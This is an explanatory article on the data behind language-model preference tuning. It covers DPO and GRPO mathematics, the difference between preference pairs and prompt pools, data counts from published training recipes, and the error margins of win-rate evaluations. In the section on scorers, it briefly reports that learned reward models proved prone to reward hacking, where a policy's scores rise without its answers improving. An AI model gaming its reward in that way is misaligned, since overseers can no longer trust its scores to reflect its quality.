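# How Much Data Preference Tuning Needs: Preference Pairs and Prompt Pools for Online Reinforcement Learning

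## What counts as data when a model is tuned on preferences?

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model, in which developers push the model toward responses that people, or some stand-in for people, judge to be better. It comes after pretraining on a very large body of text, which produces a model that can continue almost any passage, and supervised fine-tuning on example answers, which turns that model into one that responds to requests in a usable format. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes the effect of preference tuning as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, with a smaller gain in capability. The data used for preference tuning are comparisons between responses. Lambert points out in the chapter *Preference Data* that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than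 writing a good one. This is true of both human and AI labellers.

A fine-tuned model can be preference-tuned offline or online. Offline methods, of which direct preference optimization (DPO) is the best known, train the model directly on a fixed set of response pairs, with one response in each pair labelled better and the other worse. In online reinforcement learning (online RL), the model answers prompts during training, something scores the answers, and the algorithm makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. In both cases, the model being trained is called the policy, and training usually uses a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, to keep the policy from drifting too far.

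The common rule that offline tuning takes tens of thousands of preference pairs and online tuning takes a large pool of prompts compares two different units. It also leaves out the pairs used to train the reward model when an online run gets its scores from one.

### Preference pairs and the reward model

A preference pair is a prompt $x$ with two responses, a better one $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$. A person or another language model may label which response is better. Annotators often grade the difference on a five- or eight-point scale, which developers usually reduce to a binary label. Some tasks are easy to label. A correct solution to a math problem is preferred to an incorrect one, and a poem that follows the instruction to start every sentence with "g" is preferred to one that ignores it. Because the label only compares the two responses, both may be wrong, and a model can still learn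 something from the less wrong one.

The standard way to make such labels trainable is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every response has a hidden score $r^*(x,y)$ and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends on the gap between their scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take it as their starting point. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the hidden scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

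$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}} = \sigma(s_1 - s_2), \qquad s_i = r^*(x,y_i)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, each response wins half the time. If the first response scores one point higher, it wins 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, it wins 88% of the time. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, so a pair carries no information about how good either response is in absolute terms.

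Nobody can observe $r^*$, so developers estimate it. They take a language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ stands for the weights, and train it to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over it. The loss falls as the better response pulls ahead of the worse one. The result is a reward model. Developers usually train it for a single pass over the pairs, Lambert notes, because further passes tend to overfit.

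Even at this stage, the number of pairs can be misleading. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. Four ranked responses yield 6 pairs, and nine yield 36. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within one pass over the data because pairs from the same prompt overlap heavily. Grouping each prompt's pairs into one training item fixed the problem. Two datasets of 60,000 pairs could therefore be very different, since the pairs could come from 60,000 prompts with one pair each, 10,000 with 6 each, or fewer than 1,700 with 36 each.

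### How DPO uses a pair

A developer who holds a set of pairs can do one of two things with them, as Thinking Machines' *Learning from Preferences*, a guide for practitioners, sets out: train the policy on them directly, or train a reward model and run reinforcement learning against it. Both options aim at the same target, which is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

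The first term rewards high scores. The second penalizes the KL divergence, which measures, in units called nats, how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from that of the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

This problem has an exact solution on paper. The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, and divides by a normalising factor $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. Rafailov and colleagues got around it by solving the equation for the reward instead:

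$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels, and what remains is a loss that a developer can compute from the pairs and the two models alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad h(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

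Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with weights $\theta$, assigns to the whole response $y$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is its probability under the frozen reference model. The log-ratio $h(y)$ measures how much more likely the response has become since training began. The product $\beta h(y)$ serves as the reward, so there is no separate reward model to train.

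Before the first update, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose that training at $\beta = 0.1$ then raises the log-probability of the better response by 2 nats and lowers that of the worse one by 3. The margin inside $\sigma$ is now $0.1 \times (2+3) = 0.5$, and the loss is 0.47. Each pair's gradient is weighted by $\sigma$ of the negative margin, which has fallen from 0.50 to 0.38. A pair that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin barely changes the policy, so a stored pair contributes less each time training reuses it.

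The policy generates no responses during this training. Both responses in a pair were written before training started and stay fixed while the policy changes. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* describes one consequence. The loss depends only on the margin between the two responses, and the policy can widen that margin by making both less likely, as long as the worse one's probability falls further. The lost probability must shift to other responses, possibly ones that no pair covers. This is one proposed reason why online methods can do better than plain DPO, though Lambert adds that its practical effect is not well understood.

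### One update of online reinforcement learning

Of the several online algorithms, group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is the most useful for seeing what counts as data. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it, and it has become especially popular for training on reasoning tasks. A GRPO update works as follows.

1. The algorithm draws a batch of prompts from the prompt pool, the set of distinct prompts available to the run.
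2. For each prompt $x$, the current policy writes a group of $G$ responses, or rollouts, $y_1,\dots,y_G$. It samples with some randomness, so they differ.
3. A scorer gives each rollout a reward $r_i$.
4. The algorithm compares each reward with the rest of its group and so obtains an advantage $A_i$, a measure of how much better that rollout was than the policy's usual attempt at that prompt.
5. It adjusts the weights so that rollouts with positive advantage become more likely and those with negative advantage less likely, within limits.
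6. It throws the rollouts away, and the changed policy writes new ones for the next batch.

The advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) gives the form in current use, with a small constant $\delta$ that prevents division by zero:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G) + \delta}$$

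Take eight rollouts on a mathematics problem, two of them correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout shares that rollout's advantage. The policy then moves to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

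where $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy as it was when it wrote the rollouts. The ratio $\rho_i$ tracks how much more or less likely a rollout has become since then, and the clipping removes any gain from pushing that ratio beyond a band of width $\varepsilon$ on either side of 1. The last term is the same charge for drift as before. Not every recipe keeps it: *AgentMath* (2025), which trains a model to solve mathematics problems with tools, leaves the KL penalty out to encourage exploration. The older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), has a similar clipped update but trains an additional network to predict the expected reward. GRPO gets by with the group's mean, which is why it needs many rollouts per prompt.

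Advantages are measured relative to the group's mean reward, so if all eight rollouts for a prompt succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt adds nothing to the update. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives the example of a hard question that yields no correct answer in eight attempts, while an easy question receives more rollouts than it needs. A policy that solves a problem one time in twenty fails all eight attempts about 66% of the time, but with 64 attempts it fails them all only about 4% of the time. The number of useful prompts in a pool therefore depends on the current policy and the group size as well as the pool itself, and it changes as the policy improves.

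Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages on prompts where nearly every rollout succeeded or nearly every one failed. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division to remove that bias. Lambert points out that without the division, a hard problem that the policy solved once in many attempts counts for less, though it may be the most instructive item in the batch.

The grouping also makes a comparison in GRPO different from a stored pair, because the gap between two responses' advantages depends on the other responses in the group. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) gives an example with two responses whose rewards are 1.0 and 0.6. When they are the only responses in the group, their advantages differ by 2.0. When the group also includes two weaker responses, with rewards of 0.3 and −0.2, the difference shrinks to about 0.9. In DPO, the margin between two responses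 depends on those responses and their prompt, not on the other examples in the dataset.

### Where the score comes from

Step 3 of the update does not specify who or what does the scoring, but that choice determines how much labelled data an online run uses.

The traditional scorer is a reward model, which needs its own pairs. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a helpfulness reward model trained on 66,000 pairs. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, labeled the pairs by judging each one four times with the order of the responses shuffled, and the team kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. A second reward model, for safety, was trained on 106,000 prompts with single responses marked safe or unsafe, so a reward model's training data need not all be pairs. A reward model may also need new data as the policy changes, because the policy's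 responses may move away from those the reward model was trained on. *DeepSeekMath* therefore includes a version of GRPO that keeps retraining the reward model on the policy's latest outputs, mixed with 10% older data.

A judge is a general language model given written instructions for scoring a response or comparing two. A developer can use one without collecting preference pairs, although its builder very likely already tuned it on preferences. Judges may be less accurate than trained reward models. According to Lambert, they tend to score lower on tests of how well a scorer predicts preferences.

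A verifiable reward comes from a rule or a test, such as whether the final answer matches the reference answer or the program passes its test cases. It requires no preference labels, but each prompt needs an answer key or a set of tests, which limits the method to tasks that have them. The DeepSeek team used rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic because it had found that learned reward models are prone to reward hacking in large training runs, where the policy's scores rise without its answers getting better. It kept reward models for general requests, which no rule could score. Its final model was therefore trained on preference pairs, safety labels, checkable problems and ordinary prompts, and no one of those counts measures all of its data.

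### A pair and a prompt are different units

A prompt in an online pool comes without the label and two finished responses that a preference pair contains. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* lists its reinforcement-learning prompts as a separate dataset "without any human labels". Each time the algorithm draws a prompt, the current policy writes new responses to it.

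An offline run with 60,000 preference pairs contains 120,000 responses if no response appears in more than one pair. An online run with 20,000 prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt generates 20,000 × 16 = 320,000 responses in one pass. On a second pass, the offline run reuses the same 120,000 responses, while the online run generates another 320,000. The online run therefore produces more training responses from a smaller dataset, and the gap widens as training continues.

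Counting responses is not enough to compare the two runs, because responses are not equally informative. Sixteen scored rollouts imply 120 comparisons per prompt, or 2.4 million over the pool, but these comparisons overlap in the same way as the rankings that made InstructGPT's reward model overfit. The online run also samples more responses for each of fewer prompts, covering only 20,000 different prompts where the offline run may cover 60,000. All 320,000 of its scores come from one scorer. If that scorer is a reward model trained on 10,000 pairs, the whole run is based on 10,000 human or AI labels, which the reward model has extended, rightly or wrongly, to responses that no labeller saw.

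Pairs and prompts also incur costs at different stages. Most of the expense of a pair comes before training, from generating the responses and especially from labelling them. A prompt may be nearly free to collect, and the expense comes during training, when the policy generates the rollouts.

Published figures do not always distinguish preference pairs from prompts. *DeepSeek-R1* reports 66,000 pairs for its helpfulness reward model, and its table of reinforcement-learning data also lists 66,000 general prompts, with "ranked responses" as the output type. The same queries may well have served both purposes. Someone comparing dataset sizes could count the 66,000 as either pairs or prompts.

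The routes can also be combined. Online DPO draws prompts from a pool, has the current policy write responses during training, obtains a preference between them and applies the DPO loss to the resulting pairs. Many offline datasets partly resemble this approach because they include some responses from the model to be trained or a closely related one. Practitioners call such responses on-policy data, although in reinforcement-learning theory the term means only responses from the latest version of the policy.

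### Five quantities that go by the name of data size

The reported size of a preference-tuning dataset may refer to any of five quantities. The table gives each one for the two imaginary runs, assuming that the offline run makes two passes with 100 pairs per update and the online run makes four passes with 50 prompts per update.

| Quantity | Offline run, 60,000 pairs | Online run, 20,000 prompts |
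|---|---|---|
| Labelled pairs | 60,000 | None for the policy itself; a reward model needs its own |
| Distinct prompts | At most 60,000, fewer if prompts recur | 20,000 |
| Responses per prompt | 2 in each pair, fixed | 16 per pass, newly written |
| Passes over the data | 2 | 4 |
| Optimisation steps | 1,200 | 1,600 |

For online training, the number of passes is also the reuse factor, the number of times the run uses each distinct prompt. It equals the number of steps times the prompts per step, divided by the size of the pool, which here gives 1,600 × 50 / 20,000 = 4. InstructGPT's reinforcement-learning stage used 256,000 episodes, each consisting of one prompt and one response, but only about 31,000 distinct prompts, so its reuse factor was about eight. The algorithm took the episodes in batches of 512 and split each batch into eight smaller ones, which makes 500 rounds of sampling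 and 4,000 weight updates. A "step" can mean either a round of sampling or a weight update.

Researchers who study the computing cost of online training divide the total differently. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) writes the number of rollouts in a run as

$$C = B_p \cdot n \cdot M$$

with $B_p$ the distinct prompts in each step, $n$ the rollouts per prompt and $M$ the number of steps. The imaginary online run comes to 50 × 16 × 1,600 = 1.28 million rollouts. A developer could spend the same budget on 200 prompts per step for 400 steps, or on 64 rollouts per prompt for 400 steps. The size of the prompt pool does not appear in the formula at all: 1.28 million rollouts could come from 20,000 prompts used four times each or from 80,000 used once. An experiment that enlarges the pool and lengthens the run at the same time therefore cannot tell whether the extra prompts or the extra training produced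 the gain.

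## How many pairs and prompts have published training recipes used?

Several developers have published how many preference pairs and prompts they used. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) give the fullest accounts. Both describe model families from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the training data along with the models. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, gives an exact count for one stage of reinforcement learning but not for the next. The table compares these models with InstructGPT, DeepSeek-R1 and Zephyr, an early open chat model trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, an AI-labelled dataset.

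| Recipe | Labelled pairs | Who labelled them | Distinct RL prompts | Source of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | 198,000 to 1.19 million, from 33,000 prompts | People | 31,000 | Reward model |
| Zephyr with UltraFeedback (2023) | About 64,000, at one per prompt | A language model | None | None (DPO only) |
| Tülu 3, 8B (2024) | 271,409 | Mostly GPT-4o | 29,946 | Answer matching and constraint checks |
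| Tülu 3, 70B (2024) | 334,302 | Mostly GPT-4o | 29,946 | Answer matching and constraint checks |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 66,000 for helpfulness | DeepSeek-V3 | 66,000 general, plus checkable problems | Rules and tests; reward models |
| Qwen3, largest models (2025) | Number not given | People | 3,995 for reasoning; number for general tasks not given | Rules and tests; a judge; a reward model |
| Olmo 3 Think (2025) | Up to 200,000 | No one; the larger model's response counts as better | 104,869 | Rules and tests; a judge |
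| Olmo 3 Instruct (2025) | Up to 259,922 | Same rule, plus GPT-4.1 for some pairs | 171,950 | Rules and tests; a judge |

The InstructGPT pair count is calculated from 33,000 ranked prompts at 6 to 36 pairs each. The Olmo 3 pair counts are upper limits, because the team tuned the dataset size along with the learning rate and may have trained the final models on only part of each pool. Tülu 3's often-quoted total of 354,192 pairs is the size of the whole collection, and the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models each used a different selection from it.

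### Lambert's rounded figures

In the November 2026 version of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert compares the recipes that became standard in successive years. The InstructGPT recipe trains a reward model on about 100,000 prompts with compared responses, then runs reinforcement learning on about 100,000 more prompts. The Tülu 3 recipe uses about a million preference pairs and only about 10,000 reinforcement-learning prompts. By these figures, the ratio of labelled data to reinforcement-learning prompts rose from about 1:1 to 100:1 in under three years.

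The original reports show a much smaller change. Lambert notes beside the round numbers that the InstructGPT paper used 33,000 and 31,000 prompts. He is also the first author of the Tülu 3 report, and the round figures for that model are about three times too high for pairs and three times too low for prompts. The report's own counts give about 9 pairs per prompt for the 8B model and 11 for the 70B model. The figure of 10,000 prompts comes closest for the largest Tülu 3 model, the 405B. Its reinforcement-learning stage used only the 7,500 training problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics.

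Even the corrected comparison mixes units, since InstructGPT's 33,000 are prompts and Tülu 3's 271,409 are pairs. Counted in pairs, InstructGPT's ratio is between 6:1 and 38:1, and both Tülu 3 ratios fall inside that range. Prompts are probably the fairer unit, because pairs from the same prompt overlap heavily. The main Tülu 3 pipeline makes one pair from each prompt, so the number of labelled prompts grew roughly eightfold from InstructGPT to the 8B Tülu 3 model, while the number of reinforcement-learning prompts stayed at about 30,000.

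The ratio of pairs to prompts then fell again with Olmo 3, released a year after Tülu 3 by many of the same people. Its Think version, which reasons at length before answering, used about two pairs for every reinforcement-learning prompt, and its Instruct version, which answers directly, used 1.5. The pair counts are close to those of Tülu 3, but the prompt pools are three to six times as large. Lambert's two examples therefore do not establish a lasting trend toward more pairs and fewer prompts, though they do raise the question of why labelled pairs increased first.

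### How AI labelling made pairs cheap

InstructGPT's labellers had to read and rank every response. Lambert and colleagues automated that work for Tülu 3 with an extended version of the method behind UltraFeedback:

1. The team selects a prompt, which may come from the supervised fine-tuning data or be new to the model.
2. Four models, drawn at random from a larger set, each write a response. For some prompts, one of the responses comes from the fine-tuned Tülu model, which makes the data partly on-policy.
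3. GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, rates each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness.
4. The pipeline averages the four ratings, takes the response with the highest average as the better one and picks a lower-rated response at random as the worse one.

Each pair takes four responses and sixteen ratings, but no human time after the team has set up the pipeline. Making another 100,000 pairs mainly requires finding the prompts and paying for the computation.

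A less expensive model can serve as the judge. The Tülu 3 team had five language models label the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and trained a model on each set of labels. Average scores across the team's benchmarks ranged from 56.6 points with labels from Llama 3.1 70B, a smaller open model, to 57.3 with labels from GPT-4o. The team chose GPT-4o partly for its speed and lower price per request.

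Some pairs can be made without a judge. For about 20,000 of Tülu 3's pairs, GPT-4o rewrote a prompt to relax one of its constraints, such as a required number of paragraphs. A response to the relaxed prompt then served as the worse response to the original prompt, because it broke that constraint.

Ettinger and colleagues took this approach much further in Olmo 3 Think. For each prompt, they labeled a response from Qwen3 32B as better and one from Qwen3 0.6B, a model with about one-fiftieth as many parameters, as worse. No person or model compared the two responses, so the pairs needed no ratings. The team called this delta learning because it relies more on the difference in quality between the two responses than on the quality of either. Some labels must be wrong, since a small model will occasionally give the better answer, but the large gap in ability makes most of them right.

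These rows list no human labels, but Olmo 3 drew indirectly on human comparisons that are not included in its own count. It used GPT-4o and Qwen3, which had already been through preference tuning, and *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes a reward model that Alibaba trained on human preferences.

### Why checkable prompts were harder to get

Tülu 3's pool was limited to prompts available with an answer key or a test, which kept it small. Lambert and colleagues took 7,473 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K training set and 7,500 problems from MATH, all with answers. They made the remaining 14,973 prompts by adding constraints to existing instructions, using templates that each had a function to check the result. They left tasks that needed more complex checkers for later work.

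The Olmo 3 team had more to choose from, because other groups had by then released large sets of mathematics and coding problems. Several of the coding sources still needed new test cases, so the team had language models rewrite each problem, write a solution and write tests for it. It then ran each solution against its tests, kept only the problems whose solution passed more than 80% of them, and removed the failed tests from those problems.

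For the Think model, the team also filtered prompts by difficulty. Before reinforcement learning began, the 7B model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the team removed any prompt that it answered correctly more than 62.5% of the time (at least six of eight). Eight responses to each of the 104,869 prompts in the final pool would come to about 839,000, not counting responses to discarded prompts. This filtering suits a pool to a particular model, because a prompt that is useful for a weak model may be too easy for a stronger one. The team still reused the 7B model's filtered prompts for its 32B model to save time and computation.

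Pool size therefore depends partly on how strictly developers filter. The Instruct pool is larger than the Think pool in part because the team skipped the difficulty filter and chose easier mathematics and coding problems. It also contains more general chat prompts, which make up 29% of the Instruct pool and 20% of the Think pool. Rules cannot check the responses to these prompts, so Qwen3 32B judges them, sometimes against a reference answer. Such prompts are much easier to collect than problems with reliable tests.

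Alibaba filtered far more strictly. *Qwen3 Technical Report* confirms the often-repeated claim that the reasoning stage used fewer than 4,000 problems: the exact number is 3,995. The report calls them "query-verifier pairs", meaning a problem together with a way of checking its answer, so they are not preference pairs. Each problem had to be

- absent from the earlier supervised training on worked solutions,
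- learnable for the model as it stood after that training,
- as hard as possible within that limit,
- part of a set that covered a broad range of subjects.

The largest Qwen3 model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 70.1 to 85.1 over 170 training steps. The report says that a large batch helped but does not give the number of prompts per step, so it is unknown how many times the run used each problem. With 128 prompts per step, for example, it would have used each one between five and six times.

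The 3,995 problems are also only part of the data behind Qwen3. A later stage of reinforcement learning covered more than 20 kinds of task, including instruction-following, tool use and open-ended requests. Responses were scored by rules on some tasks, by a judge with a reference answer on others, and by the reward model trained on human preferences on the rest. The report's description of this stage doesn't include the number of prompts or pairs. Six smaller Qwen3 models skipped these stages and learned from the outputs of the larger models instead.

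### What human pairs cost and how they arrive

Developers who want human judgments usually buy them from a specialist company. Lambert's chapter *Preference Data* gives the example of a relatively small contract, worth about $500,000, under which pairs arrive in weekly batches over six weeks. The buyer uses the first weeks mostly for calibration, checking the batches, clarifying the instructions and discarding a larger share of the data than later. By the fourth or fifth week, the buyer hopes to see the new pairs improve the model.

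The price per usable pair depends on how many pairs the buyer discards. For illustration, if the contract delivered 50,000 pairs and the buyer kept 40,000, each usable pair would cost $12.50, not counting the buyer's own staff time. Larger contracts can work very differently. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that never went into a final model.

Collecting human pairs takes scheduling as well as money. The pairs are most useful when they are on-policy, so a developer cannot stockpile them years in advance. The model, training code and evaluations have to be ready when the batches begin to arrive, or the data goes stale. Annotators for mathematics and coding are in such demand that buyers must book them weeks ahead, and buyers may be unable to move the dates if they realise a later start would be better. The process can also be long. Meta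 collected preference data for Llama 2, a 2023 model, in 14 stages.

Contracts can also prevent a buyer from releasing the data. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no developer of an open model has released both its full human preference data and an account of how it collected them. The largest recent human datasets released for models are in NVIDIA's HelpSteer series, including HelpSteer3-Preference. Even public data can be hard to use. The Tülu 3 team left HelpSteer2 out of its final data because some prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users had posted online without agreeing to their use in training.

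These costs and restrictions explain why many new projects begin with AI labels. Human labels are still used, though, and Lambert says the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. The published recipes are more informative about open models than about the leading commercial ones.

### Newer recipes are harder to count

By 2026, several developers had adopted multi-teacher on-policy distillation, which makes a single count of pairs or prompts less informative. As Lambert describes it, developers first train a separate expert model for each area, such as coding or mathematics, with its own supervised data and reinforcement learning. They then use the experts as teachers for one final model. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 each had more than ten of these experts, and Kimi K3 had nine.

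The table does not cover how distillation uses prompts. The smaller Qwen3 models learned through a simpler version of distillation with one teacher. The student model wrote a response to a prompt, and training moved its next-token probabilities closer to the teacher's. The prompt needed no preference label, answer key or reward. A full count for a model distilled from ten experts would have to include each expert's training data and the prompts for the final distillation, some of which may overlap. GLM-5, another recent model, adds three stages of reinforcement learning before the distillation.

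### A recipe records what its developers used

We can't tell from these numbers how much data a model needed. To find out, a developer would have to train the same model on different amounts of data while keeping everything else the same. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 report some experiments of this kind on their preference data, but deadlines, licences and the data already available also affected the sizes of the final datasets.

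Limited computing resources restricted how much data some recipes used. The 405B Tülu 3 model gained more than five points on MATH within 25 steps of reinforcement learning. Its score was still rising at 75 steps, when the team stopped training because it had run out of computing resources. At 1,856 responses per step, the run used about 139,000 responses, or nearly 19 for each of the 7,500 problems.

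Similarly, Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3's 32B Think model for 750 steps, released it, and then continued to 2,300 steps. The longer run added at least four points on AIME and 20 on IFBench, a test of precise instruction-following, but lost five points on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality scored by a language model. Both versions used the same prompts, so the number of prompts cannot explain the difference.

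Scores from before and after a stage are somewhat more informative. DPO on 271,409 pairs raised the 8B Tülu 3 model's average across the team's benchmarks from 60.6 to 64.7, and reinforcement learning on checkable prompts then raised it to 65.1. For the 70B model, DPO raised the average from 72.6 to 76.2, and reinforcement learning left it unchanged. These results don't show that pairs are more useful than prompts, because reinforcement learning came after DPO had already made some of the available gains, and it targeted only mathematics and precise instructions. With a larger and more varied prompt pool, reinforcement learning raised Olmo 3 Instruct 32B's score on the 2024 AIME from 35.2 to 67.8.

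DeepSeek-R1's developers used only rule-based rewards in the first large stage of reinforcement learning and added preference reward models later, once the model already reasoned well, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). The last stage hardly changed results in mathematics and code. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that it improved scores by 25% on AlpacaEval and 17% on ArenaHard, both tests of responses to user requests. Because the order of stages can matter, the same 66,000 pairs might have had a different effect on a model without the earlier training.

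The models also had very different amounts of supervised training before preference tuning. Tülu 3 trained on 939,344 example answers and Olmo 3 Think on about 2.3 million, many of them written by stronger models, whereas Lambert puts the InstructGPT recipe at about 10,000. The later models may already have learned from examples some of what InstructGPT had to learn from human comparisons. Lambert observes that matching a recipe's results becomes easier and takes less data as the recipe ages, so even an accurate count from 2022 or 2024 may overstate what a developer would need to reach the same quality now.

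## How few preference pairs produce a measurable gain?

A few hundred preference pairs can change a narrow behaviour, such as tone, enough for a small test to detect. For general assistant quality, 6,000 randomly chosen pairs produced a clear gain in one experiment and none in another that used the same starting model. Many claims about smaller datasets, or about exactly how the gain changes with dataset size, depend on differences smaller than the test's error.

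### The error in a win rate

Most studies of preference tuning report a win rate, the share of test prompts on which a judge prefers the tuned model's response to an opponent's. The test prompts are only a sample of what users might ask, and another sample would give a slightly different result. If every prompt counts as an independent win or loss, a win rate $p$ over $N$ prompts has a standard error of

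$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a rate near 50% has a standard error of 1.76 points and an interval of about 3.5 points either way. MT-Bench, an older test of chat quality, has 80 questions, which widens the interval to 11 points either way.

The margin of error is larger when a study compares two tuned models by their separate win rates against the same opponent, because both rates contain error. It is also larger when a study reports wins minus losses, because turning a loss into a win adds one win and removes one loss, which moves this score twice as far as a win rate. The table gives 95% margins in percentage points for results near an even split.

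| Judged prompts | Win rate | Difference between two win rates | Wins minus losses, no ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±13.9 | ±19.6 | ±27.7 |
| 80 | ±11.0 | ±15.5 | ±21.9 |
| 400 | ±4.9 | ±6.9 | ±9.8 |
| 805 | ±3.5 | ±4.9 | ±6.9 |
| 2,400 | ±2.0 | ±2.8 | ±4.0 |

Published errors are close to those the formula gives. *ConfPO* (2025), which compares variants of DPO, reports a standard deviation of 1.3 points for a model with a 16.0% win rate on AlpacaEval 2, and the formula gives 1.29. *AlphaPO* (2025), a similar comparison, reports standard deviations from 1.25 to 1.47 points.

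Comparing two tuned models prompt by prompt can shrink the margin. A prompt that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other, so pairing their results removes some of the noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points to reach significance if the analyst compares only their averages. Pairing the results by problem reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers to each problem reduces it to between 2 and 4.

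Averaging cannot remove all of the error. Wang separates prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. If a team trains a model with three random seeds and tests all three versions on the same 80 questions, the spread between their scores contains no data noise, so it can be small even when a new set of 80 questions would give a different result.

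The margins in the table are best read as minimums, because the choice of judge adds further error. Simulations in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) show that adding test items does not reduce the variation due to the judge, its instructions and its sampling temperature. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate by Messing that typical reported standard errors are 40 to 60% too small. On that estimate, AlpacaEval's 3.5 points would become roughly 6 to 9. The formula is also least reliable on small tests. *Position* (2025) advises against this kind of approximation with fewer than a few hundred items and recommends alternatives such as Bayesian intervals.

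Before training, a research team can calculate how many test prompts it needs, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends. A test needs about 4,900 judged prompts, six times as many as AlpacaEval has, for an 80% chance of detecting a true rise in win rate from 50% to 52%.

### Tens and hundreds of pairs

*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (Feng and Yang, 2026) used the smallest datasets. Feng and Yang trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, to continue Shakespeare's sonnets. The model received the first three lines of a sonnet and wrote the other eleven. In each preference pair, Shakespeare's own lines were the better response and one of the model's attempts was the worse. Feng and Yang scored the results with chrF, which measures how many short character sequences a text shares with the original,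 on a scale of 0 to 100.

Feng and Yang built the pairs in three ways. Using sonnets that the model had already seen in supervised training gave 97 pairs and a gain of 0.19 points. Holding back half of the sonnets from that training gave 65 pairs and a gain of 0.28. Pairing each of those 65 sonnets with five worse responses gave 325 pairs, but every pass of DPO left the model worse than it started. The extra pairs added no new prompts, and Feng and Yang think the repetition made training unstable.

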